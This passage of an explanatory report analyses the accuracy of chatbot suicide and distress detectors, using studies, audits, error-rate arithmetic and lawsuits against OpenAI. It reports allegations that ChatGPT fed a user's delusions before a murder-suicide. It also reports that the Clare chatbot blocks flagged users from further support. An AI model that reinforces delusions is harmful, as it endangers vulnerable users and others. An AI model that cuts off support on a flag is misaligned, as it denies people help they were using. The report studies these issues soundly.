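| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 11% | 17% | 51% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 53% | 66% | 91% |

The high precision in the bottom row is for repeat self-harm, not suicide. Precision would be lower than the table suggests for a hospital that wanted to act in the first days or weeks, because fewer people harm themselves in a month than in a year. After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, for example, 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks. At a likelihood ratio of 20, precision is 58% over the year and 30% over the four weeks.

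In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the tools also missed more than half of those who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. Sensitivity for self-harm was much higher, at 82%, in studies that compared selected cases with selected controls, but that design is known to exaggerate accuracy. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias. Spittal and colleagues concluded that the tools are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They want hospitals to assess the needs of every patient who has self-harmed and offer effective aftercare, without first sorting patients by risk.

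### Does a distress detector have to predict anything?

Other researchers think critics judge prediction tools by the wrong standard. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argued that a tool should give a probability instead of a label such as "high risk". If a tool gives each of 100 people a 5% risk and five of them die, the estimate was accurate for the group, but a high-risk label would have been wrong for 95 people. They also argued that net benefit, which weighs the good and harm done by acting on a prediction, matters more than precision.

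In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) later reviewed 167 models and found five that performed well on new data. They called blanket criticism of such models "not evidence-based". But they also found that the development of all 167 models had a high risk of bias, and that the developers had checked whether predicted risks matched actual outcomes for only 15. Fazel, an author of both papers, helped develop one of the five models that performed well.

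The other four come from the study by Simon and colleagues, which Spittal and colleagues also included in their analysis. In that study, the model for suicide after mental health visits ranked patients well. Given a random patient who later died and a random patient who did not, it would score the one who died higher about 86% of the time. Yet only about 0.3% of the patients it flagged died within 90 days. Both sides can accept these numbers and still disagree about whether such a tool is worth using.

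A chatbot's distress detector can be useful whichever side is right, because it doesn't have to predict death. Spittal and colleagues left out studies that only measured suicidal thoughts, so their results don't show how well software recognises someone who is suicidal now. McHugh and colleagues found that suicidal thoughts are a poor predictor of suicide, but wrote that everyone who expresses them needs a careful clinical assessment, because the thoughts indicate significant distress.

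Judging flags by whether the person later dies by suicide would also make successful help look like an error. If someone tells a chatbot that she plans to kill herself, sees a helpline banner, calls and survives, the flag counts as a false positive for a tool meant to predict suicide. The same flag is correct for a tool meant to detect present distress.

This defence is strongest for mild responses, such as a banner or a more supportive reply. If a company alerts a relative or calls the police because it believes someone's life is in danger, it is making a prediction, and the low precision of such predictions matters again. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature falls in between, since reviewers look for a serious safety concern, not just distress. If they decide not to notify anyone, the detector may still have been right that the user was having suicidal thoughts.

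## How accurate are detectors on real conversations?

Most published accuracy figures for distress detectors come from test sets with a far higher proportion of crisis messages than real chatbot conversations contain, partly because real crisis messages are so rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a researcher would have to read about 200,000 random messages to find 100 that do. It is much quicker to write or collect crisis messages and mix them with harmless ones.

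Precision measured on such a mixture doesn't carry over to live traffic. *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* describes a crisis detector with 98% precision and 83% sensitivity on 178 test messages, 104 of which were crises. That means it caught about 86 crises and wrongly flagged two of the 74 harmless messages. With the same error rates on traffic where 0.5% of messages are crises, precision would be about 13%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only two false flags, and the true figure could plausibly be as low as 4% or higher than 50%.

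### The harmless messages matter most

Correcting for prevalence takes only arithmetic, but it is harder to know whether the harmless messages in a test set resemble the ones a detector will process in use.

Verily, a health technology company, tested its own crisis filter on two datasets in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*. The filter is a language model with detailed instructions. For the first dataset, Verily used language models to write 1,800 messages, half of them about crises such as suicide, psychosis, eating disorders and abuse. The filter missed 9 of the 900 crises and wrongly flagged 7 of the 900 harmless messages. The second dataset was 794 messages selected from a public NVIDIA collection, again half of them crises. The filter caught nearly the same share of crises as before, but it wrongly flagged 56 of the 397 harmless messages.

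The researchers ran two general content moderation tools on the same messages, and projected what precision each system would have if 0.5% of messages were crises:

| System | Dataset | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision at 0.5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 38% |
| Verily's filter | NVIDIA | 98.2% | 85.9% | 3.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | Verily | 41.9% | 99.9% | 68% |
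| OpenAI's moderation model | NVIDIA | 88.2% | 89.9% | 4.2% |
| NVIDIA's NeMo guardrail | Verily | 75.9% | 75.6% | 1.5% |
| NVIDIA's NeMo guardrail | NVIDIA | 90.7% | 88.6% | 3.8% |

The harmless messages in Verily's dataset were about topics such as appointments, insurance, lab results and diet, which are easy to tell apart from a crisis. The crises were fairly easy to recognise too, since in 91% of them the person stated the risk directly. The messages selected from NVIDIA's collection centred on suicide and self-harm, so the harmless ones were probably much more like crisis messages.

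Live traffic contains both kinds. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's harmless messages are as difficult as those in the second dataset, and Verily's filter never flags the other 98%. Its precision at 0.5% prevalence would then be about 64%. If the difficult share is 10% instead, precision falls to 26%. Choosing between these figures requires examining the chatbot's traffic.

The 68% projection for OpenAI's tool is especially fragile because it depends on a single false flag among 900 harmless messages. A second false flag would lower it to 49%. The tool also missed 523 of the 900 crises. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI built the tool to find harmful content and it has no category for some of Verily's crises. It caught 68% of the messages about suicide but only 10% of those about neglect.

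Verily had an obvious stake in these results. It funded the study, built the filter and generated the first dataset, and eight of the nine authors were employees with equity in the company. The two clinicians who labelled the first dataset were among those eight. Their labels agreed almost perfectly, which is another sign that the messages were easy to classify. All the messages were in English, and the filter processed each one without the rest of its conversation. Despite its stake, Verily concluded that false alarms at low prevalence rule out fully automatic use, and that people would have to check the flags.

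A test set can also be harder than live traffic. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) described a detector for messages that patients sent to clinicians at Cerebral, an American online mental health provider. On a test set of 481 messages, a third of them crises, its precision was 35% and its specificity was only 12%. The team then ran it on all 102,471 messages that patients sent in October 2022. Precision rose to 66%, even though only about 0.5% of these messages were crises and nearly every flag would have been false at the test set's error rates.

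The researchers traced the difference to how they had built the test set. To collect enough crises, they had taken all the messages from the week before each recorded crisis, so many of the harmless messages came from people who were already doing badly. In October the detector mostly processed short, routine notes.

The 97.0% specificity reported for live use covers only messages that had already passed a keyword filter. If specificity had been 97.0% for every message, precision would have been about 15%. Across all messages, the detector wrongly flagged about 270 of some 102,000 harmless ones, a specificity of roughly 99.7%. The study contains two different counts of the crisis messages that the keyword filter removed, 4 and 28, which imply a sensitivity of 97% or 93% for the whole system. Daily precision ranged from 48% to 85%. The messages came from patients in treatment writing to a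 clinic, so the results may not apply to people chatting with a general chatbot.

### What companies have measured on live chatbots

Almost no accuracy figures are available for the largest chatbots. In a 2026 review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues at the helpline Crisis Text Line called research on real-time detection in consumer chatbots "virtually nonexistent".

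OpenAI publishes test results, but the tests weren't designed to measure how accurately ChatGPT detects distress in real conversations. Those in its October 2025 announcement used deliberately difficult conversations, and the company warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses improved by 39% in simulated suicide and self-harm cases where the risk emerged across several conversations. Neither announcement gives the share of real crises that ChatGPT recognises, or the share of unaffected users that it wrongly treats as being in crisis.

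Studies often use simulated users instead of real ones. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had clinicians and a language model rate how safely chatbots behaved in 90 simulated conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. But the clinicians gave mixed ratings for how realistic the simulated users were, so a model that matches expert judgement on these conversations could still do worse on real ones.

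The fullest public test on live conversations is *Beyond Simulations*, Slingshot AI's audit of its therapy chatbot, Ash. The chatbot can offer crisis resources in its replies, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and can trigger a banner. To look for crises that both safeguards had missed, Slingshot had a language model judge every conversation four times.

The sample was 10,000 random conversations each from September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. Two psychologists read each conversation that the judge flagged and the classifier didn't, and a third settled any disagreement.

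| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge runs required for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, the classifier had also flagged | 300 | 156 |
| Psychologists read | 276 | 68 |
| They confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed cases without crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

In September, 231 of the 276 conversations that the psychologists read were false alarms. They couldn't keep up, so Slingshot tightened the threshold for December from one run in four to three in four. The psychologists then read three quarters fewer conversations, and the share they confirmed rose from 16% to 51%. Nobody checked the flags on which the judge and the classifier agreed, so these percentages don't measure the judge's overall precision.

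The September data give some idea of what the stricter threshold might have missed. The judge flagged 318 of that month's conversations in only one or two runs, and the researchers found no one at risk among them who had received no crisis resources. This is only partly reassuring, because the psychologists read just 276 conversations that month and so cannot have read all 318. The classifier must have flagged the others, which the audit counted as successes without checking whether the person was at risk. It is also unclear how many of September's 45 confirmed cases the stricter threshold would have dropped. The chatbot had offered resources to 42 of those 45 people, so a dropped case would not necessarily have been a missed crisis.

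All three failures involved self-harm, but the reviewers could not confirm a suicide risk. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the session. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no helpline number. In the third, the chatbot calmed the user without mentioning any resources.

Slingshot reported a failure rate of 0.38%, which is 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. Many of those 800 were false alarms, and the rate is 3.8% among the 80 cases that the psychologists confirmed. That probably overstates Ash's overall failure rate, because these 80 were cases that the classifier had missed. The same three failures are 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations.

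### The random sample of 600

None of this could show how many true cases the judge itself had missed. The researchers therefore drew 600 random conversations from the 20,000 and had clinicians read them without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six conversations, or 1%. At the December threshold, the judge had flagged 11 of the 600, including all six true cases:

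| | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 6 of 6 (100%) | 54% to 100% |
| Specificity | 589 of 594 (99.2%) | 98.1% to 99.7% |
| Precision | 6 of 11 (54.5%) | 23% to 83% |

The chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six conversations. Six cases are too few to show that the judge is close to perfect, because a judge that catches only 80% of true cases would still catch all six about a quarter of the time (0.8^6 = 26%).

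The precision also depends on how common true cases are, and on Ash they make up about 1% of conversations. If they made up 0.1%, a judge with the same error rates would have a precision of about 11%.

If 1% of the 20,000 conversations are true cases, there are about 200 of them. The psychologists confirmed 80 that Ash's classifier had missed, so it would have caught at most 60%. That figure is very uncertain, because the prevalence could be as high as 2.2%, which would raise the limit to about 80%. In one case, a user had worked out a private code of shapes and colours for levels of risk, which the chatbot could interpret but the classifier couldn't.

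Four of the study's six authors worked for Slingshot, which also helped fund a fifth author's research. The company deserves some credit for publishing the numbers needed for these calculations. Users who agreed to share their conversations may differ from those who didn't, and people who choose a therapy chatbot may talk about suicide more openly than ChatGPT's users do.

The definition of a true case affects these figures too. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), 18 of 94 test messages counted as crises under one clinician's definitions and 26 under another's. If all 18 were among the 26, a detector that flagged exactly those 18 would have 100% sensitivity under the first clinician's definitions and 69% under the second's.

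Delusions seem even harder to detect. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used a language model to label real chat logs from people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The model agreed only moderately with human labellers. Because it produced false positives, the paper recommends using it only for broad statistics or for choosing which text people should read.

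### Counting errors when cases are rare

The simplest way to measure a detector's errors is to have people label every conversation in a random sample and compare their labels with the detector's flags. This gives unbiased estimates of all its error rates, but it is slow. Even if the detector catches every true case, the sample must contain at least 36 of them for the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to lie above 90%. At Ash's prevalence, that means reading about 3,600 conversations. At the 0.15% that OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT users, it means reading a week of messages from 24,000 people.

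Statisticians call the earlier limit, 3 divided by the sample size, the rule of three. It applies when a sample contains no errors of the kind being measured. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the limit is 3/n.

Slingshot used this rule for its sample of 600 conversations. It found none in which someone at risk had received no crisis resources, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/600, or 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of conversations involved anyone at risk, so a 0.5% failure rate would mean that Ash failed about half the people who needed help. For a rare condition, the limit has to be much lower than the prevalence to be useful for estimating missed crises.

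Researchers can save a lot of reading with stratified sampling, which means dividing the conversations into groups and reading a larger share of some groups than others. They might read every flagged conversation, one in ten of those that scored just below the threshold, and one in 1,000 of the rest. To estimate the total number of true cases, they count each one found in the second group as ten and each one found in the third as 1,000.

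Reviewing flagged users measures precision very well but sensitivity badly. Among a million ChatGPT users, the earlier detector, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would flag about 11,300 people, 1,350 of them correctly. Reviewers who check 1,000 of the flagged users will find about 119 true cases, enough to estimate precision at between 10% and 14%.

The detector also misses 150 people among the 989,000 unflagged users. If reviewers check 1,000 of these users, they will most likely find none of the 150. By the rule of three, there could still be almost 3,000 missed cases, so sensitivity could be as low as 31%. Checking 20,000 users would turn up only about three missed cases.

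Reading more conversations from just below the threshold helps if the missed cases are there. It wouldn't help with someone like the Ash user with the private code, whose messages might get a very low score. If one such person turned up in the group where reviewers read one in 1,000 conversations, the estimate would rise by 1,000 missed cases.

The worst option is to check only the flags. In the same example, reviewers who did this would find 1,350 true cases and no missed ones, and might conclude that the detector has perfect sensitivity. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Slingshot's main audit had a similar problem, because psychologists would never have seen a conversation that neither the judge nor the classifier flagged. The random sample addressed this, but it was small. At Cerebral, staff reviewed unflagged messages as part of their normal work, so they had some chance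 of noticing the detector's mistakes.

### Working back from flags to prevalence

A company usually knows exactly what share of users its detector flags. It may want to know what share are really in distress, and the two can be very different. The flag rate is the bottom half of the earlier formula for precision:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for prevalence gives

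prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it for language models that grade text, which produce false positives and false negatives just as medical tests do. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two error rates from a separate set of human-labelled examples and reporting a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates.

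Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 0.25% of ChatGPT's users in a week. If its specificity is 99.9%, the calculation is (0.25% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or 0.17%. Slightly different specificities give very different answers:

| Specificity | Implied prevalence | People per week at 1.2 billion users | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.28% | 3.3 million | 100% |
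| 99.95% | 0.22% | 2.7 million | 80% |
| 99.9% | 0.17% | 2.0 million | 60% |
| 99.8% | 0.06% | 670,000 | 20% |
| 99.75% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

If specificity is 99.8% instead of 99.9%, the estimated prevalence falls by two thirds. At 99.75%, false alarms would account for every flag. Below that, the formula gives a negative prevalence, so at least one input must be wrong. Sensitivity matters much less. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate at 99.9% specificity would rise only from 0.17% to 0.19%.

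To tell a specificity of 99.9% from one of 99.8%, a company would need to check about 10,000 unaffected users. It would expect about 10 false flags in the first case and 20 in the second. OpenAI has not said whether it corrected its figure of 0.15% of weekly users for such errors.

The Ash audit has enough data to try the formula. In December the judge flagged 2.24% of conversations. With the sensitivity and specificity from the random sample, the formula gives a prevalence of 1.4%, reasonably close to the 1% that the clinicians found by reading. But using the two ends of the interval for specificity gives estimates from 0.3% to 1.9%.

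*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 100%, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. A good distress detector avoids that problem but has another in the numerator, where the formula subtracts one tiny number from another of about the same size.

The correction also assumes that the detector's error rates are the same on live traffic as on the labelled examples. This assumption can be badly wrong. The false positive rate of Verily's filter was 18 times higher on the second dataset than on the first.

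Low sensitivity causes the opposite error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that checked the work of automated transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. On one set of conversations, it flagged nothing. The paper concluded that a flag rate near zero from such a checker is almost no evidence about the true rate. A company whose detector rarely flags anything can't take that as evidence that its users are fine.

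### Other languages

Most of this evidence is in English. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), newer moderation models are reported to cover up to 119 languages, but much of their training data is machine-translated from English. A model trained this way could easily miss local slang for suicide, or euphemisms people use because the subject is taboo.

In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) used transcripts from Lebanon's national suicide prevention line to train language models to recognise high-risk calls, meaning those in which the caller had mentioned a method, an intention or a plan. They tested the models on 60 calls, 18 of them high-risk, in the original Levantine Arabic and in machine-translated English.

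| | High-risk calls caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on the Arabic text | 12 of 18 | 3 of 42 | 80% |
| Best model on the English translation | 16 of 18 | 6 of 42 | 73% |

Translating the calls into English seems to have helped, which is surprising because translation can introduce errors. The researchers suggest that models may have learned so much more from English text that it outweighs what translation loses. But the confidence intervals for sensitivity overlap a lot (44% to 84% in Arabic and 67% to 97% in English). The results also depended on the model. The general-purpose model that did best on the translation caught only 10 of the 18 calls in Arabic, while a model built for Arabic caught 12 in either language.

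Training on helpline calls made a large difference. Before this training, the model built for Arabic found none of the 18 high-risk calls, while the general-purpose model found 11 using translations of the calls. A company that used an Arabic detector without such training might see very few flags and assume nothing was wrong.

The precision figures come from a sample in which 30% of calls were high-risk, so precision would be far lower on a general chatbot. The labels were the helpline operators' assessments, and the sample left out calls longer than ten minutes.

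Other comparisons come from tests of how well models judge the severity of depression, a related but different task. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) tested models on simulated patients in four languages, and every model did best in English. The drop in other languages was largest for small models. DeepSeek-R1-8B, for example, fell from 98% accuracy in English to 67% in Hindi and 63% in Bengali. Small models are also the cheapest to run on every message, so a company may be tempted to use one as its first filter.

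A model can be about equally accurate in two languages but make different kinds of errors in each. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o, now an old model, was right 45% of the time with English prompts and 43% with Chinese ones. But it underestimated severity only in Chinese in 43 cases, and only in English in 11. This is much like having a higher threshold for Chinese speakers. If a distress detector behaved the same way, Chinese speakers would get fewer false alarms and more missed crises, even with a single threshold for everyone.

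An overall sensitivity figure can hide a large gap between languages. If 5% of the people in distress write in a language where sensitivity is 60%, and sensitivity is 90% for everyone else, overall sensitivity is still 88.5%. To find the gap, a company has to measure sensitivity separately in each language, with enough true cases in each. Data sources are starting to appear. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) uses real messages from public Chinese group chats on Telegram, and *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) brings together datasets on depression and suicidal thoughts in Arabic, Bengali, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and Thai. Neither consists of chatbot conversations, and people may write differently to a group of strangers than to ChatGPT.

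### Young people

Cerebral's detector did about as well for its youngest patients as for everyone else. Among 5,579 messages from people aged 18 to 21, Swaminathan and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 98% and a precision of 70%. That group had only about 40 crises, so the interval for precision runs from 57% to 82%, and the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

The study had no patients under 18, the age group ChatGPT's parental alerts are meant for. In the simulated tests that Zuromski and colleagues reviewed, chatbots handled direct statements about suicide much better than hints, ambiguous remarks or warning signs spread over several messages. The reviewers consider these indirect ways of expressing distress typical of teenagers. They found no studies of real conversations between young people and chatbots, so nobody outside the companies knows how often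 a detector misses a teenager in crisis.

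## What do missed crises and unwarranted referrals cost?

The detector in the ChatGPT example misses 180,000 people a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Most of them will survive without any help from a chatbot. The CDC's figures for 2024 imply that at most about 1% of the American adults who planned a suicide attempt died by suicide that year. If ChatGPT's users face a similar risk, up to about 1,900 of the people missed in one week would die by suicide within a year, and more would attempt it and survive.

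Flagging all of them wouldn't have prevented all of those deaths. A flag does nothing by itself, and a banner does nothing for someone who closes it. The cost of a missed crisis is therefore only the harm that a response would have prevented:

cost of a missed crisis = harm without a response × share of that harm the response would prevent

If a banner prevented one death in 50, for example, those 180,000 misses would lead to up to 38 additional deaths. The share of deaths prevented is hard to measure and probably differs a great deal between a banner and a phone call from a worried parent.

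### Deaths that led to lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes their complaint, which alleges that OpenAI's own system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, although he had been discussing suicide for months.

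If these numbers are right, the detector got the last image wrong but had already flagged the same user hundreds of times. The case would still count as a missed crisis if nobody acted on those flags. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or had people review the messages. A threshold of 90% would have left only 23 of the 377 flags. A rule that counted flags per user could have detected the rise from two a week to 20, though it might also wrongly flag a novelist who is finishing a book.

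OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer to the court, the company wrote that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also wrote that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and had told the chatbot that people close to him ignored his cries for help (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI's lawyers also blamed his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The parents have since amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards on self-harm conversations in the months before he died (Ostrovsky, 2025).

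The two accounts are partly compatible. If ChatGPT did suggest getting help more than 100 times, it kept giving the mildest response as the flags became more frequent. A more sensitive detector might only have produced more such suggestions. OpenAI introduced alerts for parents a month after the family sued, but no one can know whether an alert would have saved him.

Those alerts existed by the time Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His parents allege that 23 days before his death he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that OpenAI warned neither them nor the authorities, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Its alerts reach only parents who have linked their account to their child's.

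A missed crisis can also harm someone other than the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. Both estates have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including a belief that his mother was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed his estate's case to continue alongside his mother's case in state court, but did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

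No court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI is liable for any of these deaths. California has coordinated many of the cases, including Raine's, in one proceeding in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) cites a motion that covered eight of them, including five about the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The number of cases was still growing in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted 13 new complaints in two days, eight of them from state attorneys general. An earlier case against a different chatbot company, Garcia v. Character Technologies, might have produced a ruling on some of the same questions, but it settled first, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

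Lawsuits can show how a crisis might be missed, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. They come from families who found the chat logs and got a lawyer, while people helped by a banner have no reason to sue. The complaints also contain only the excerpts one side chose from very long conversations. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances, though it has an interest in making that argument.

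### Do people use the help they are offered?

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) studied what people do after their post is flagged as a possible crisis. The trial ran on Koko, an app where people post about stressful situations and other users reply. Over six weeks in 2017, 29,304 people posted, and 1,580 of them (5.4%) wrote a post that Koko's classifier labeled a possible crisis. When the classifier was less than 95% confident, three trained moderators read the post, which took little more than a minute on average.

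Everyone with a flag saw a list of crisis services. Koko had also randomly assigned half of its users to get an extra prompt, which worked like this:

1. The app asked how likely the person was to try the services on the list.
2. Those who answered "very likely" (22%) carried on using Koko as usual.
3. The others got a menu of common reasons for not wanting to contact a crisis service.
4. When they tapped a reason, they could read two or three sentences that acknowledged the concern and corrected any misconception behind it.

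Of the reluctant users, 53% said they just wanted to chat, 43% didn't want anyone to call the police, and 31% felt their thoughts were too intense.

Koko later asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services, and 41% answered. Of those, 48.9% of the people given the extra prompt said yes, compared with 39.8% of the others. If nobody who didn't answer had tried a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, and Koko would have to show the prompt to about 23 flagged users to get one more to contact a service. The results also depend on people reporting their own behaviour truthfully, and Morris co-founded Koko.

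Both groups saw the list, so the trial can't show what effect the list had. This matters for chatbots because a helpline banner is much more like the list than the extra prompt.

Van der Burgt (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tried a similar idea on the website of the Dutch national helpline, which offers an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts. The trial included people who had severe suicidal thoughts and weren't already very likely to contact the helpline. Each participant chose a reason for their reluctance. One group then read a message that addressed their chosen reason, with quotes from counsellors and someone who had sought help, while the other read the helpline's standard advice.

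| | Koko | Dutch helpline |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 1,580 | 1,222 |
| People with a result | 652 (41%) | 772 (63%) |
| What the trial measured | Saying they had used a crisis service | Clicking a link to the helpline |
| With the new prompt or message | 48.9% | 33.1% |
| Without it | 39.8% | 35.7% |

The tailored message made no clear difference to clicks, although people who read it said they were somewhat more likely to contact the helpline later. The results may differ from Koko's because the Dutch trial measured what people did, while Koko relied on what they said. Jaroszewski and colleagues also thought that asking people about their intentions might have made some of them more likely to seek help. That could explain the different results too, because everyone in the Dutch trial answered that kind of question, so the effect would not appear as a difference between the groups.

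About a third of each Dutch group clicked the link, whereas fewer than 10% of the people who normally take the self-test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. But this comparison wasn't randomized. People who volunteer for a study may be more willing to seek help, and the trial ended with a button that led straight to the helpline.

People who contact a crisis service usually feel better in the short term. Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, reviewed 24 studies of services for adults with suicidal thoughts. Telephone and text services consistently reduced distress and suicidal thoughts. Results were mixed for an online peer forum, where 35% of users felt better, 12% felt worse and most of the rest noticed no change. Many of the studies compared the same people before and after a call, without a control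 group. People tend to call when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway.

A referral might even do harm. *Impact of online mental health screening tools* found that people who used self-tests that referred them to in-person care were 73% more likely than users of other tests, at any given time afterwards, to search for ways to end their lives. The study was observational, and these tests may attract people who are already in a worse state.

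Koko's results suggest that a company might gain more from improving its response than from improving its detector. In the ChatGPT example, the detector correctly flags 1.62 million people a week. If 16.1% of them used a crisis service after seeing a list of services, about 260,000 people would get that help. A detector that missed nobody would raise this to 290,000. Keeping the same detector but adding a prompt as effective as Koko's would raise it to 330,000. This estimate is optimistic, because the Dutch trial found no such effect and Koko's users had come to the app for emotional support, which most ChatGPT users have not.

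### When the banner is unnecessary

An unneeded banner does very little harm. If each of the 12 million false flags in the ChatGPT example takes five seconds of someone's time, the total is about 17,000 hours a week, but each person loses only a few seconds. Some people may find the banner patronising, especially if they see it every time they work on the same story.

It is also hard to tell who didn't need a referral. Koko let users say the flag was a mistake. About 18% of flagged users said they weren't in crisis, and another 17% said they had been writing about someone else. Yet among those who answered the follow-up question, 41% of the first group and 48% of the second said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspected that some had denied a real crisis, perhaps because they were afraid of the police. Others may have wanted advice for a friend. A company that counts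 every dismissed banner as a false alarm will probably overestimate its false alarms.

The opposite mistake is to rely on the test set. Jaroszewski and colleagues expected about 9.5% of flags to be false, as in their test on labelled posts. But the classifier's published error rates imply that roughly a fifth of those posts were crises. Crises may be rarer in live use, which would make a larger share of flags false.

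The mildest response does much more harm if the software also withdraws support. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* describes Clare, a mental health chatbot that directs people to helplines and blocks them from further use when it detects suicidal thoughts or severe distress. Its developers have chosen to flag too much rather than too little, and human moderators read the flagged content to reduce false positives. People can lose access to support they were using whether Clare flags them correctly or by mistake, and Koko's results suggest that many people in crisis would rather chat than get a helpline number.

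### Strangers and relatives

When a company sends a flagged conversation to a human reviewer, the user loses some privacy even if the reviewer correctly dismisses it as a false alarm. The reviewer has still read the conversation, which may be about an illness, an affair or another person's secrets. In the ChatGPT example, reviewers would read about seven false alarms for every true case.

eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* cites Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert who didn't think AI could understand distress well enough to respond properly on its own. But she also thought human moderation would raise privacy concerns.

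Review does protect people from a worse intrusion, a false alert to their family. Suppose reviewers read all 13.6 million flagged conversations in the ChatGPT example, dismiss 95% of the false flags and pass on 90% of the true ones to a relative. About 1.5 million relatives would get a justified alert and 600,000 an unneeded one, compared with 12 million unneeded alerts without review. Strangers would read the conversations of 12 million people who showed no suicidal intent, but 11.4 million of those people would avoid a false alert. The reviewers would also dismiss about 160,000 true cases, which would become missed crises.

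Whether this is a good exchange depends on how bad each intrusion is, and people will disagree about that. Some would much rather have an anonymous reviewer read their chats than have their mother get a message about suicide. A false alert may badly frighten a relative, and the user then has to calm them down by explaining a private conversation. Some users may also stop confiding in the chatbot.

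Even a correct alert can do harm if it reaches the wrong person. Reviewers reread apparent false alarms from the crisis app SafeUT and found that a third involved abuse. If a teenager is in distress because a parent is violent, alerting that parent could put the teenager in more danger. An adult who sets up Trusted Contact in ChatGPT can choose someone safe, but ChatGPT's alerts about teenagers go to the parent with the linked account.

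### What happened when schools did this

American schools have been sending this kind of alert for years. Thousands of school districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. The companies don't publish their false alarm rates. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, used data that the AP obtained from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, through a public records request.

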